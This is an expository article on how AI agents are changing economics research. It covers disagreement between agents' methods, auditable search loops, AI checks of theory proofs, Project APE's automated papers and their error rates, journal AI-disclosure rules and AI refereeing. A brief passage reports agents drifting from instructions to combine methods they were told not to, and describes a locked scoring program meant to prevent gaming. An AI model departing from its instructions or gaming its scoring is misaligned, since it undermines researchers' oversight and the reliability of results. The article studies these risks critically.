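The agents disagreed about trading volume, for example, because they were told to find out whether daily volume had changed, but not how to measure it. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it rose by about 6% a year. Sixty counted shares and found that it fell by almost 5%. Neither group made a mistake, because the fund's price rose during the period, so investors could trade fewer shares worth more money. A reader who saw only one of the reports would not know that the conclusion depended on the choice of measure.

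The choice of method also varied by model. For market efficiency, every Opus agent used one kind of measure, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. Running the same model many times can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. All 150 agents estimated a straight-line trend, and none used the period-to-period changes that are common among human analysts.

Gao and Xiao then tried to narrow the spread of the agents' results. Written reviews by other AI agents left it almost unchanged, but reading the five highest-rated reports reduced it by 80% to 99% within some types of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, since 62 of the 87 agents that had used one measure of efficiency switched to the one in the top reports. Agreement between agents that have seen one another's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

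AI agents sometimes explore as wide a range of methods as people do. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with human teams that had analysed the same data on immigration and social policy. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the humans, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications. Prompting the agents with an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas the estimates of biased human analysts had shifted. However, Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle wording in a prompt could push agents to search for specifications that confirmed a published result.

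Because agents are cheap to run, they can also help readers judge how robust a result is. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao had one agent list the reasonable ways to analyse the data in a published paper. A second agent removed the invalid ones, a third ran the rest, and a fourth checked the work. They tested ten papers, mostly on information systems, and produced 1,755 estimates. In six papers, at least 93% of the valid specifications for the main result had the same sign as the published one. The share that was also statistically significant ranged from zero to 78%. Checking a paper took hours and cost tens of dollars. However, the agents decided which choices were valid and which significance test to use, and a paper's authors might reasonably dispute those decisions. A stricter test lowers the share of estimates that are significant.

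### Keeping a record of the search

An AI agent that can try hundreds of specifications can find one that fits the data by luck. To guard against this, Minchul Shin's *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* proposes logging every attempt and testing the winning specification on unused data. The search uses four files: the researcher's instructions, the only script the agent may edit, a scoring program it may not change, and the log. The researcher runs the final test once, on data that was never in the agent's workspace.

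Shin applied this method to forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A simple average of professional forecasts is hard to beat, so the agent searched for a better way to combine them. Shin ran three searches, totaling 661 attempts, on forecasts for 2000 to 2016. He then tested the best combination from each on data from 2017 to 2025. The table gives the forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

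| Method | Data used in the search | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best method from the original study | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three winners did well on the data used in the search, but their advantage shrank on later data, and the third did worse than the simple average. Even the second search's improvement is not statistically significant, partly because 36 quarters is a small sample. A researcher who saw only the first column would have expected an improvement from every method.

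The log also showed that the agents had drifted from the task. The instructions told them to improve one forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. The second search, which had the best scores, ended with a largely different method. Shin also points out that a language model may have learned about the later years during training, so data the agent has never opened may still not be new to it. The approach also works only if researchers report every search. Someone who ran three searches and published only the second log would make the result look far more reliable than it is.

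### Checking economic theory

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked chatbots to check four published theory papers with errors that he had helped to identify or correct. The papers were Tirole (1985), Kocherlakota (1992), Miao and Wang (2018), and Stachurski and Toda (2019). The table shows each model's first response.

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
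| Tirole, 1985 | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Accepted the result, with minor objections |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | Accepted the proof | Accepted it, with minor objections | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Found gaps in the proof |

Toda concludes that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but does not reliably locate one. This conclusion rests mostly on the Tirole paper, since ChatGPT Pro did well on the other three papers from the first prompt. But those prompts told it which result to check, and a correction or critique of each of the three papers was already public, so it may have been in the model's training data.

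The Tirole test is cleaner because Toda ran it in May 2026, soon after *Econometrica* published the correction, with web search and memory switched off. However, a working paper had been online since July 2025. ChatGPT Pro missed the main error until Toda asked about the step that contained it. It then agreed that the step was unjustified and, after several more prompts, produced a counterexample with a complete proof. The counterexample differed from the published one, which suggests that the model was not simply recalling it. Toda warns that newer models may behave differently, and four papers are too few to estimate how often AI misses an error.

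Formal proof checking can find gaps that nobody suspects. A person or an AI rewrites a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to do this for papers in economics and computation. The project had found no fatal mistakes, but it had found unstated assumptions and several true theorems with incorrect proofs, which the AI agent replaced with new proofs. The process uses a lot of computing, and it checks only the mathematics, so a correct theorem can still rest on assumptions that make no economic sense.

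*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) proposes rules for developing new theory with language models, including having a second model look for errors in the first one's proofs. In its examples, the output that looked most finished was the least verified, so good prose is a poor guide to whether AI-written theory is correct.

### Choosing questions

The evidence is best for tasks with a known answer. Several teams have measured how often AI agents reproduce published results, since they can score each attempt against the original numbers. Error detection is also easy to score when researchers know where the errors are. Evidence on writing research papers is weaker, because the main experiment involved other kinds of text and the trial with economics students has no reported results. For literature searches and data collection, economists mostly have demonstrations and personal accounts.

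The quality of a research question can't be checked against an answer key, and in all these experiments people chose the question before AI started work. The students in the trial write about assigned topics, and the extensions that Schwartz and colleagues counted begin with questions that the original authors chose. The most relevant evidence is a comparison of AI-written papers with published ones, which, according to *The Economist*, found that they differed mostly in their ideas rather than their execution.

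An experiment could measure this more directly. Economists could develop proposals on topics they chose, and a random half would use AI, but only to find and refine the question. Experts would rank the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The organisers could also follow the projects for several years, because experts may misjudge an unusual idea at first.

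## How good are the papers that AI writes from start to finish?

AI agents can now write complete economics papers that look like real research, but most of those that researchers have checked contain serious errors. Project APE at the University of Zurich produced 1,000 policy papers between January and April 2026, and an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of them. When a language model compared the project's papers with published ones that spring, it rated the published paper higher about five times out of six. Language models also judged that the AI papers lagged further behind in their ideas than in their execution. Newer systems may write better papers, but researchers have checked their output less.

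### How Project APE makes a paper

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) because nobody rigorously evaluates most policies, and an automated system could cover far more of them. According to Big Muddy's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), in February 2026 a person still had to choose some settings for each paper, including the policy area, the method, the period of the data and how much risk to take with the idea.

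The system does the rest. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, a summary of the methods of the Zurich group that runs the project, describes these steps:

1. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, proposes research questions, and other language models rank them.
2. It downloads real data from public sources. If the data for a question are not available, it switches to another question instead of inventing numbers.
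3. It writes the code, runs the analysis and drafts the paper.
4. Other models review the theory, the tables and figures, and the prose, and write referee reports. Claude Code then revises the draft.
5. Automated checks scan the code for invented data and test whether the results reproduce. A paper that fails receives extra losses in the tournament, as if it had lost matches it never played.

Eleven models from seven companies do the ranking and reviewing, so that no model evaluates its own work.

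The project relies on public data, which limits what it can study. If states publish attendance figures, an agent could compare attendance in states that adopted free school breakfasts with attendance in states that did not, but it could not apply to a ministry for pupils' records, which might show which children ate the breakfasts.

### The tournament

A Google language model compares the finished AI papers with one another and with 43 papers published in 2025 and 2026, nine in the *American Economic Review* and 34 in *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. It picks the better paper in each pair without being told which papers AI wrote. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because language models can favour a text for its position. It is instructed to reward new questions, credible research designs and openness about limitations, and to penalise weak designs and missing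 robustness checks.

The project uses Microsoft's TrueSkill system to convert wins and losses into ratings. TrueSkill estimates each paper's quality, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The project ranks papers by μ − 3σ, so a paper can't reach the top with a few lucky wins. For example, a paper with a μ of 30 and a σ of 4 scores 18, and ranks below a paper with a μ of 27 and a σ of 2, which scores 21. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that on 13 April 2026, published papers averaged 27.8 and AI papers 12.3.

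The AI papers' win rate against published papers was 3.5% on 12 February 2026. By April it was about 17%, according to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026). The two figures can't measure improvement without a common judge, and between those dates the project replaced its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also added hundreds of papers. A less discerning judge would raise the weaker side's win rate even if the papers were no better. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if the new judge had picked at random in 29% of matches and otherwise agreed with the old one, that alone would have raised the rate from 3.5% to 17%.

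An AI judge has other weaknesses. The project chose a Google model because Anthropic's models might favour papers written by Claude, but a Google model could still favour AI prose in general. Zampa notes that the judge's training data may also have included the published papers, perhaps as working papers. A judge that only compares manuscripts can also miss coding mistakes that don't show in the text.

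Human judges would avoid some of these problems. In February the project planned to have people evaluate a sample of 1,000 papers. By September, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote that the cost of skilled labour had made it impossible to review them all.

The published papers are also very strong opponents, because leading journals had already accepted them. Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, had an agent write a paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market in about three and a half hours. In *Claude Code 29*, he argues that the better test is whether such papers can get past the first editorial screening at field journals, where most economists publish. A paper could pass that test even if it lost every match in the APE tournament.

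### Checking the papers with AI

People could not check every paper, so the project needed automated verifiers and needed to know how reliable they were. Reliability depends on both recall, the share of errors that a verifier finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are right. If a paper has ten errors and a verifier issues twelve warnings, nine of them correct, the verifier's recall is 90% and its precision is 75%.

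Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott first wrote CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of the errors that a policy evaluation can contain. They then measured the share of known errors that each verifier found. By September 2026 they had tested 80 combinations of models and settings. The highest share rose from 30% to 99% in about eighteen months, reaching 99% in July with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

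The 99% recall applies to papers with a single known error, and recall falls when a paper contains several. The precision test, in which an expert judged the warnings, used an older model, so there is no matching precision figure. The verifiers' confidence scores are too unreliable to show which papers still need a human reviewer.

The team finished scanning its 1,000 papers by September and found errors in all of them, *The Economist* reported in November (quoted by Cowen). Of these, 842 had at least one severe error, and some of those had an invalid headline result.

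The claim that no paper was free of errors is less informative than the count of severe errors, because even a few false alarms per paper would produce that result. If a verifier raised an average of three false alarms per paper, at random, only about 5% of perfect papers would get no warning. False alarms could also inflate the count of severe errors.

Missed errors would make the count of papers with severe errors too low, though probably not by much. A paper with three severe errors is counted if the verifier finds any one of them. If the verifier has an independent 70% chance of finding each error, it flags the paper 97% of the time.

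### A thousand AI papers and a hundred published ones

For a comparison with human economists, *The Economist* used 100 papers accepted by the top five journals, which it had checked with Refine, a research-verification company co-founded by the economist Ben Golub. Refine chose the papers at random from those accepted in the first nine months of 2026. One paper in ten had a grave error. Most of the 4,158 flagged issues were about interpretation or about text that did not match the tables.

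Placed side by side, the results suggest that AI papers are about eight times as likely to have a serious error, 84% against 10%. *The Economist* warned that the two exercises are not directly comparable, and there are several reasons why:

- Refine and the Zurich team used different definitions, so a "severe" error in one count might not be a "grave" one in the other.
- A person looked for serious errors in the published papers, whereas the figure for the AI papers came from an AI verifier.
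- The published papers had passed peer review, often after several rounds of revision. The AI papers had passed only the project's own automated review, so first drafts by economists would be a fairer comparison.

Refine's own figures also vary widely. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that Golub has said Refine finds problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. In the sample of 100 papers, it flagged an average of 42 issues per paper. The results depend on what counts as a problem, and Refine has a commercial reason to find many.

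Even so, a stricter check would have to clear about 740 of the 842 papers for the AI papers to match the 10% rate of the published ones. AI papers from early 2026 probably did contain more serious errors than papers in the top five journals, but we can't tell from these figures how many more. Running one verifier on both sets, with a person reviewing the severe cases in each, would give a much better estimate.

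### The dominance of difference-in-differences

AI papers also use a narrower range of methods. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) examined 592 papers from Project APE and found that 64% described their design as difference-in-differences or an event study, a related method that traces an effect over time. Another 20% used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as an income limit for free school meals. About 74% of the APE papers mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of NBER working papers in empirical microeconomics.

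Li had a language model classify each paper by its main method and compared 912 APE papers with 41 of the published papers from the tournament.

| Main method | AI papers | Published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 74% | 24% |
| Regression discontinuity | 11% | 15% |
| Several methods combined | 6% | 20% |
| Instrumental variables (using an outside factor that changes who is exposed) | 5% | 17% |
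| Description without a causal design | 2% | 10% |
| Randomised trial | 0.2% | 10% |

Some of this concentration follows from how the project works. The agents collect no data of their own, so they can't run a trial, and they look for policy changes, which suit difference-in-differences. People also chose the method when setting up at least some of the papers, which may explain part of the concentration.

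Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that difference-in-differences looks mechanical but depends heavily on judgement. An agent can easily find the years in which states introduced free school breakfasts, download attendance figures and run the regression. But if states introduced breakfasts because attendance was already falling, the other states are a poor comparison group, and the result could be wrong even if the code is correct. A researcher has to know why each state introduced breakfasts to notice this problem.

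At the NBER Summer Institute, Goldsmith-Pinkham demonstrated the kind of work AI agents do well. He used an agent to rebuild a 2017 study of the mortgage market on newer public data in about three hours, then extended the study with newer statistical methods (*New tools for research in the age of AI*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026). He thinks this was easy because the agent was following existing work, and that thinking of new questions is much harder. He also warned of "verification debt", the unchecked work that builds up as a researcher delegates more to AI.

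### Crowded fields

If agents are best at following existing work, their papers should be better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. Zampa tested this on 981 AI papers and 41 published ones. He used a language model to place each abstract on a map of about 1.7 million economics abstracts, with similar texts close together. He then compared how crowded each paper's part of the map was with the paper's tournament rating.

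Zampa's main measure was the Elo rating, best known from chess. AI papers averaged 1,263 points and published papers 1,743. Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in crowdedness went with a rating 45 points higher. On the usual Elo scale, 45 points raises the chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to 56%. That is less than a tenth of the gap between AI and published papers, so unfamiliar topics explain little of it.

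Among published papers, the association was 11 points and not distinguishable from zero. But with 41 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from −34 to 56, so the association could be as large as the one for AI papers. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant on the TrueSkill score but not on the Elo rating.

The tournament judge could produce the same pattern if it gave higher marks to familiar topics. Zampa thinks this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judge would then have favoured published papers on crowded topics too. But the estimate for published papers is so imprecise that this is only weak evidence. Ratings by economists of a sample of both kinds of paper would be a better test.

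If the pattern is real, agents would mainly add to research on established topics. Zampa worries that this could become a lasting problem if institutions also hired fewer young researchers, who might otherwise have opened up new topics.

### Ideas and execution

Li tried to measure how much of the gap between AI papers and published ones comes from the idea and how much from the execution. To isolate the idea, Li had a language model condense each paper's abstract and introduction into 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional, meaning good enough for a top-five journal. The average probability was 47% for published papers and 17% for AI papers.

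To measure execution, Li had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and score them from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The last column shows Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Criterion | AI papers | Published papers | Gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why the effect arises, and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
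| Research design | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| Writing | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

The AI papers matched the published ones only on robustness checks, which agents can run in large numbers. The AI papers' data were weaker partly because they came from public sources.

The overall gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li adds the two and concludes that ideas account for 71% of the difference (2.23 / 3.13). Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median published paper on both measures, although 585 beat the lowest published score on both.

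The 71% figure is less precise than it looks. Li notes that averaging the two idea models produced a larger gap than either model gave alone, so using just one would lower the figure. Both models were also trained mostly on publication decisions in management research, not economics. One rated 73% of the published papers as good enough for the top five journals, although only about a fifth had appeared there. Its ratings may therefore reflect how successful papers present their ideas as well as the ideas themselves.

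Separate evidence suggests that agents do better when someone else supplies the question. Serafin Grundl asked AI agents and human economists to estimate the same causal effects. Their median estimates were similar, and humans produced the most extreme ones, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). AI reviewers ranked the work of all three agents above that of the humans. These results fit Li's conclusion, though AI again did the judging.

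### Finance papers by the hundred

In finance, some researchers find results by computer search and then automate the writing. Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov started with 30,000 signals (company characteristics that might predict stock returns), kept 95, and had a language model write 380 papers about them, according to *Finance & Econometrics Applications*, a list of projects on Velikov's website.

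A search this large will find many patterns by chance. If none of the 30,000 signals predicted anything, about 1,500 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Keeping only 95 signals, or 0.3%, is much stricter, but the quality of the 380 papers still depends on how well the screening separated real signals from chance patterns. Good writing may also make a false result more convincing.

The project produced an average of four papers per signal. If those four offered different theories for the same result, each could look like a successful test of its own theory, and a reader who saw only one could not tell that the result came first. Economists can also write a theory to fit a result they already have, but a language model makes it easy to do so hundreds of times.

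Another finance researcher, Lopez-Lira, has published a catalogue of 22 papers that an automated system wrote from start to finish. He has also released a version of the system that others can copy, so they can produce such papers without building the software themselves.

### Furman's experiment

In August 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman built a system called Paperwright to see how far AI could get with almost no help. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman 2026) describes how it works. A user types a topic, and Claude does everything else. It chooses a question, reads the literature, gathers data, and writes a time-stamped analysis plan before it sees any results. It then writes the paper, sends the draft through simulated referees, and checks each number, quotation and citation against its source. On 18 November, Furman typed one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum-wage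 increase and had a 90-page paper three hours later, he told Wallsten in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026).

Furman has posted five papers with their prompts, and some of the prompts are much longer than a sentence. The prompt for a paper on data centres and electricity prices, about 200 words long, specifies the question, the price data, the statistical estimators and a theoretical model with at least three propositions. Another prompt, on who buys US government debt, describes the gap in earlier research that the paper should fill. Neither paper tests whether AI can find a good question, because the prompts supplied the questions.

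The data-centre paper is 65 pages long and covers 182 American counties. It found no detectable change in household electricity prices in the six years after a county's first data centre opened, but its most cautious estimates allow for anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 4.5%, which would add nearly $7 to a monthly bill of $150. The paper on government debt reports that one of its planned tests failed because it needed surprise announcements about debt sales, and the Treasury's advance guidance leaves almost none.

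Furman told Axios that AI is more factually reliable than any human "if done properly", with agents that check facts, but less creative than the best economists (Irwin 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). Irwin found the papers remarkably competent, but not good enough to win a young economist tenure. Furman hopes economists will use AI to write better papers rather than more of them.

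Furman's claim about reliability is hard to reconcile with the severe errors in 842 APE papers. Newer models and stricter checks may explain the difference, since he built Paperwright months after Project APE finished its papers. But checking that every number matches its source doesn't show that the research design is sound. Furman warns that nobody has verified or reviewed his papers and that they may contain mistakes. He has posted their replication packages so other economists can check them.

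## Can journals and referees still tell good papers from weak ones?

Referees can still tell good papers from weak ones to some extent, but they can no longer use polished prose as a sign of quality. AI models can do part of the checking by giving useful judgements of whether a paper is correct and clear, but tests have not shown that they can identify important papers. Most leading economics journals now ask authors to disclose AI use, and arXiv limits how many papers each person can submit.

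### Prose as a signal of quality

Readers often take careful writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is, using the preprints from their study of output. They scored every abstract of at least 100 words with a version of the Flesch formula, a standard measure of readability:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

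Longer sentences and longer words raise the score. An abstract that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores −29, and one that averages 30 and 2.0 scores −7. The formula doesn't measure meaning, so a muddled abstract can score as high as a precise one.

The team measured quality by whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. On all three archives, AI-assisted abstracts were more complex than the rest. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared for promotional language and for the share of clauses built on words such as "highlighting", and it remained after adjusting for field and month of posting.

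The team repeated the test on 7,243 papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR in 2024, which publishes its referee reports even for rejected papers. They found the same reversal when they used the referees' scores in place of publication.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. The complexity may instead show how little an author edited the chatbot's text, and authors who skip that step may be careless elsewhere too. Either way, referees were not fooled on average, since they gave the most elaborate AI-assisted papers lower marks, but they could no longer use complex prose as a quick sign of quality.

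A hypothetical example shows how AI could make good writing a less reliable sign of a strong paper. Suppose half of all submissions are strong, and 80% of the strong ones but only 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 73% chance of being strong. If AI raises the well-written share to 95% of strong papers and 90% of weak ones, that chance falls to 51%, and an editor has to read the whole paper to learn more.

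The evidence for economics is weaker. A preprint posted in January 2023 had at most 18 months to get published, while leading economics journals take an average of 26 months just to accept a paper. Many good economics papers on SSRN must therefore have counted as unpublished, and those that counted as published came out in faster journals.

### Why this affects measures based on acceptance

Every journal-based measure of quality assumes that referees choose as well now as they did before ChatGPT. In the first version of the Basel study, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch found that AI-assisted writers' average journal placement rose by 2.0% in 2024. The second version put the rise at about 1%. Gains that small could come from better English alone if referees were still rewarding polish in 2024. But if referees had begun to mark down anything that sounded like a chatbot, placement would understate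 the quality of AI-assisted work, and placement data can't show which of these happened.

Kusumegi and colleagues measure quality by publication and referee scores, so the reversal they find may not mean that elaborate AI-assisted papers contain weaker research. If referees dislike AI-sounding prose, these papers will do worse even when the research is just as good. Ratings from experts who read only the methods and results, rewritten in a uniform style, would separate the two explanations.

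Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may turn to the author's reputation or university. Referees already respond strongly to names. Huber and colleagues invited 3,300 potential referees to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known coauthor, an experiment described in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). When the invitation and manuscript showed only the laureate's name, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they showed no name and 65% when they showed only the coauthor's. More weight on reputation would hurt young researchers and those whose language is far from English, the groups that have gained most from AI.

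### Disclosure rules

The American Economic Association asks authors to describe any use of AI in preparing a manuscript when they submit it. The stated purpose, in the version printed by the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, is to help the association understand how authors use AI. The policy also bars authors from listing AI as a coauthor and makes them solely responsible for checking its output. The *Journal of Labor Economics* asks for a statement in the acknowledgment footnote, where readers can see it, but only if AI wrote or substantially rewrote text. An economist who uses Claude only to correct grammar must therefore disclose this when submitting to the association, but not to readers of the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

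Most journals leave rules on AI to their publishers. Goldsmith-Pinkham checked the top 50 journals ranked by RePEc, a database of economics research. Of these, 34 had only a publisher's rule and four had no public rule, which leaves 12 with guidance of their own. Authors can easily miss a publisher's rule. Wiley requires authors in all its journals to disclose AI use, but Goldsmith-Pinkham found no mention of this when submitting to *Econometrica*, which Wiley publishes.

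Goldsmith-Pinkham does not oppose disclosure, but asks what decision it is meant to inform. The medical journal *JAMA* asks authors for the name and version of the software and the dates of use, which might help someone repeat the work. But a referee learns almost nothing about whether the results are right from a sentence saying that the authors used ChatGPT and take full responsibility.

In the online magazine *ProMarket* in January 2026, Filimonovic and colleagues argued for disclosing AI use rather than banning it. They argue that under a ban researchers would keep using AI but hide it, so editors could no longer distinguish someone who polished their English from someone who generated a whole paper. A ban would also do the most harm to the researchers who gain most from AI. They oppose using AI detectors for enforcement because these often flag text by non-native speakers as AI-generated.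 The newest detectors may have less of this problem, though nobody seems to have settled whether that holds for academic prose.

One proposal is for each article to include a short standard statement, in a field of its own, saying whether the authors used AI for language, coding or drafting. Its proponents expect readers to give less weight to polish and more to new ideas and solid data once such statements are routine. They also concede that referees may not yet know all the ways in which AI can damage research, so stable journal placement may partly reflect flaws that nobody caught.

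The proposal's weakness is that authors have a reason to stay silent even without a ban, because readers may think less of a paper that discloses AI use. Far fewer NBER papers disclose it than contain text that a detector flags. A required field with fixed options would probably help, since leaving out an acknowledgment is easier than ticking a false answer.

### Caps, suspensions and fees

arXiv has acted on the number of papers directly. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers a month, in any field. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, which relies on volunteers. The archive received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier, and staff and moderators had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, according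 to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, because moderators have to read them too.

The cap did not visibly reduce submissions in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Submissions might have risen faster without the cap, and one month of data is too little to tell.

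The cap will probably do little. It applies to the person who submits the paper, not every author, so coauthors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A team of four can still post eight papers a month. Few economists post close to 24 papers a year, so the cap restricts a handful of very prolific people and doesn't affect the far larger number who have gone from one paper a year to two.

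arXiv also punishes careless use. Authors whose papers contain unchecked AI output risk a one-year suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The evidence has to be beyond dispute, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers. This catches authors who did not read their own paper. It can't catch a weak paper with accurate references.

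Journals can charge for submissions, which arXiv doesn't do. The economic case for higher fees is that each submission uses editors' and referees' time, and the author pays for little of it. Writing a paper used to take so long that few people bothered to submit hopeless work. AI has cut that time, and a fee could replace some of the lost deterrent.

Suppose a publication is worth $5,000 to an author and submitting takes no effort. A $125 fee then deters only authors who think their chance of acceptance is below 2.5%, while a $500 fee deters those who think it is below 10%. *Econometrica* charges about $125, or $50 for students, according to *Econometrica Submission Guidelines 2026*, a guide from Manusights, a company that offers to scan manuscripts. Fees may already have reduced submissions at the American Economic Association's journals and at *Theoretical Economics*.

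Unlike disclosure, a submission fee doesn't depend on honest authors or AI detectors. But it screens out weak papers only if their authors recognize the weakness. It is also a greater burden for a doctoral student or an economist at a poor university than for a professor who pays from a grant. Discounts reduce this problem, and a journal could refund the fee for every paper it sends to referees.

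### Testing AI as a referee

If AI produces more papers, it might also help to judge them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on 1,220 economics papers. They took ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked journals, added 100 articles from unranked journals that charge authors to publish, and had AI models write 120 fake papers. They then removed author and journal names and had four language models referee the papers as if for a top five journal. The models rated each paper from 1 (definite rejection) to 6 (acceptance without changes).

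All four models gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals, including within most subfields. They rated papers from unranked journals about a point lower than papers from the top 25. The ratings depended on the content, since one model, Google's Gemma, gave ratings that hardly varied with journal rank when it received only 1% of each text.

A model's ratings can help a journal rank papers but not decide how many to publish. The average rating ranged from 3.7 for the strictest model to 5.7 for the most generous, and a journal that followed the most generous one would accept nearly everything.

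The fake papers were a harder test. Most models rated them about as low as papers from the bottom quarter of the ranked journals, but GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point above papers from the top 25, after adjusting for length. That result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the fakes averaged 1,427 words and the published papers more than 12,000. AI agents in 2026 write full-length papers, so this part of the study is weak evidence of how the models would rate them.

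The team also tested for bias by putting different authors on the same 330 papers. Three of the four models rated a paper higher when it carried a prominent economist's name than when it was anonymous, and the models also favoured universities such as MIT. Human referees have this bias too, but editors can remove it from an AI referee by deleting the title page.

### Correct, clear, but important?

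*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* tested which parts of a referee's judgement LLMs can supply. It had GPT-4o score 276 papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the NBER's finance programme, then checked which of them the three leading finance journals had published within two years. The model's training data ended before the meetings, so it could not have included the outcomes. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published, a chance of about 9.4% rather than 6.5%.

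The table shows how well each separate score predicted publication. A coefficient of 0.69 means that a score one standard deviation higher doubles the odds of publication. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

| What the model scored | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Clarity of exposition | 0.67 | 0.49* |
| Significance of the question | −0.14* | 0.39* |
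| Originality | −0.07* | −0.15* |

GPT-4o's scores for significance and originality still predicted nothing when it was given a well-known guide for referees that stresses the importance of the question.

Only 18 of the 276 papers reached one of the three journals, so the estimates are rough. GPT-5's coefficient for significance is not clearly smaller than its coefficient for correctness. Conference organisers had already chosen these papers, partly for their importance, which leaves less variation for a model to detect. In the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, however, most models' scores for originality and impact rose with journal rank. The models may be able to tell a paper in a leading journal from one in the hundredth-ranked journal, but not to predict which of a group of strong papers will reach a leading journal.

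### What authors find useful

Referees also advise authors on how to improve a paper. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) tested AI feedback on 44 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. They asked each paper's authors to rank three AI reports on it by usefulness. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from systems they had built, in which several AI agents debate the paper, and they expected these systems to win. All three reports had the same length and layout, and the authors ranking them did not know which was which.

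The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above one debating system and 0.57 places above the other, although the second used about thirty times as much text processing. If every author ranked all three without ties, the average ranks were about 1.6, 2.2 and 2.2.

Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. Three AI judges almost always ranked it last. Relying on one of them, Gemini, would also have reversed the authors' preference for the single pass. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about every study that uses a language model to judge research, including the Project APE tournament. It doesn't prove the authors right, though. They may have valued the journal's report because it led to a published paper, and they judged how useful the reports seemed, not whether the advice improved anything.

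For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers' strengths included statistics and methods. Their typical faults included missing the norms of a field, making unrealistic demands and complaining that something was missing when the paper stated it. They also tended to repeat one another, so three AI reviews offer less variety than three human ones.

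### What journals allow

The rules for referees differ even between journals in the same field. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* lists the rules in force at the end of September 2026.

| Journal | What referees may do with AI |
|---|---|
| *Econometrica* | Use it, but form an independent evaluation |
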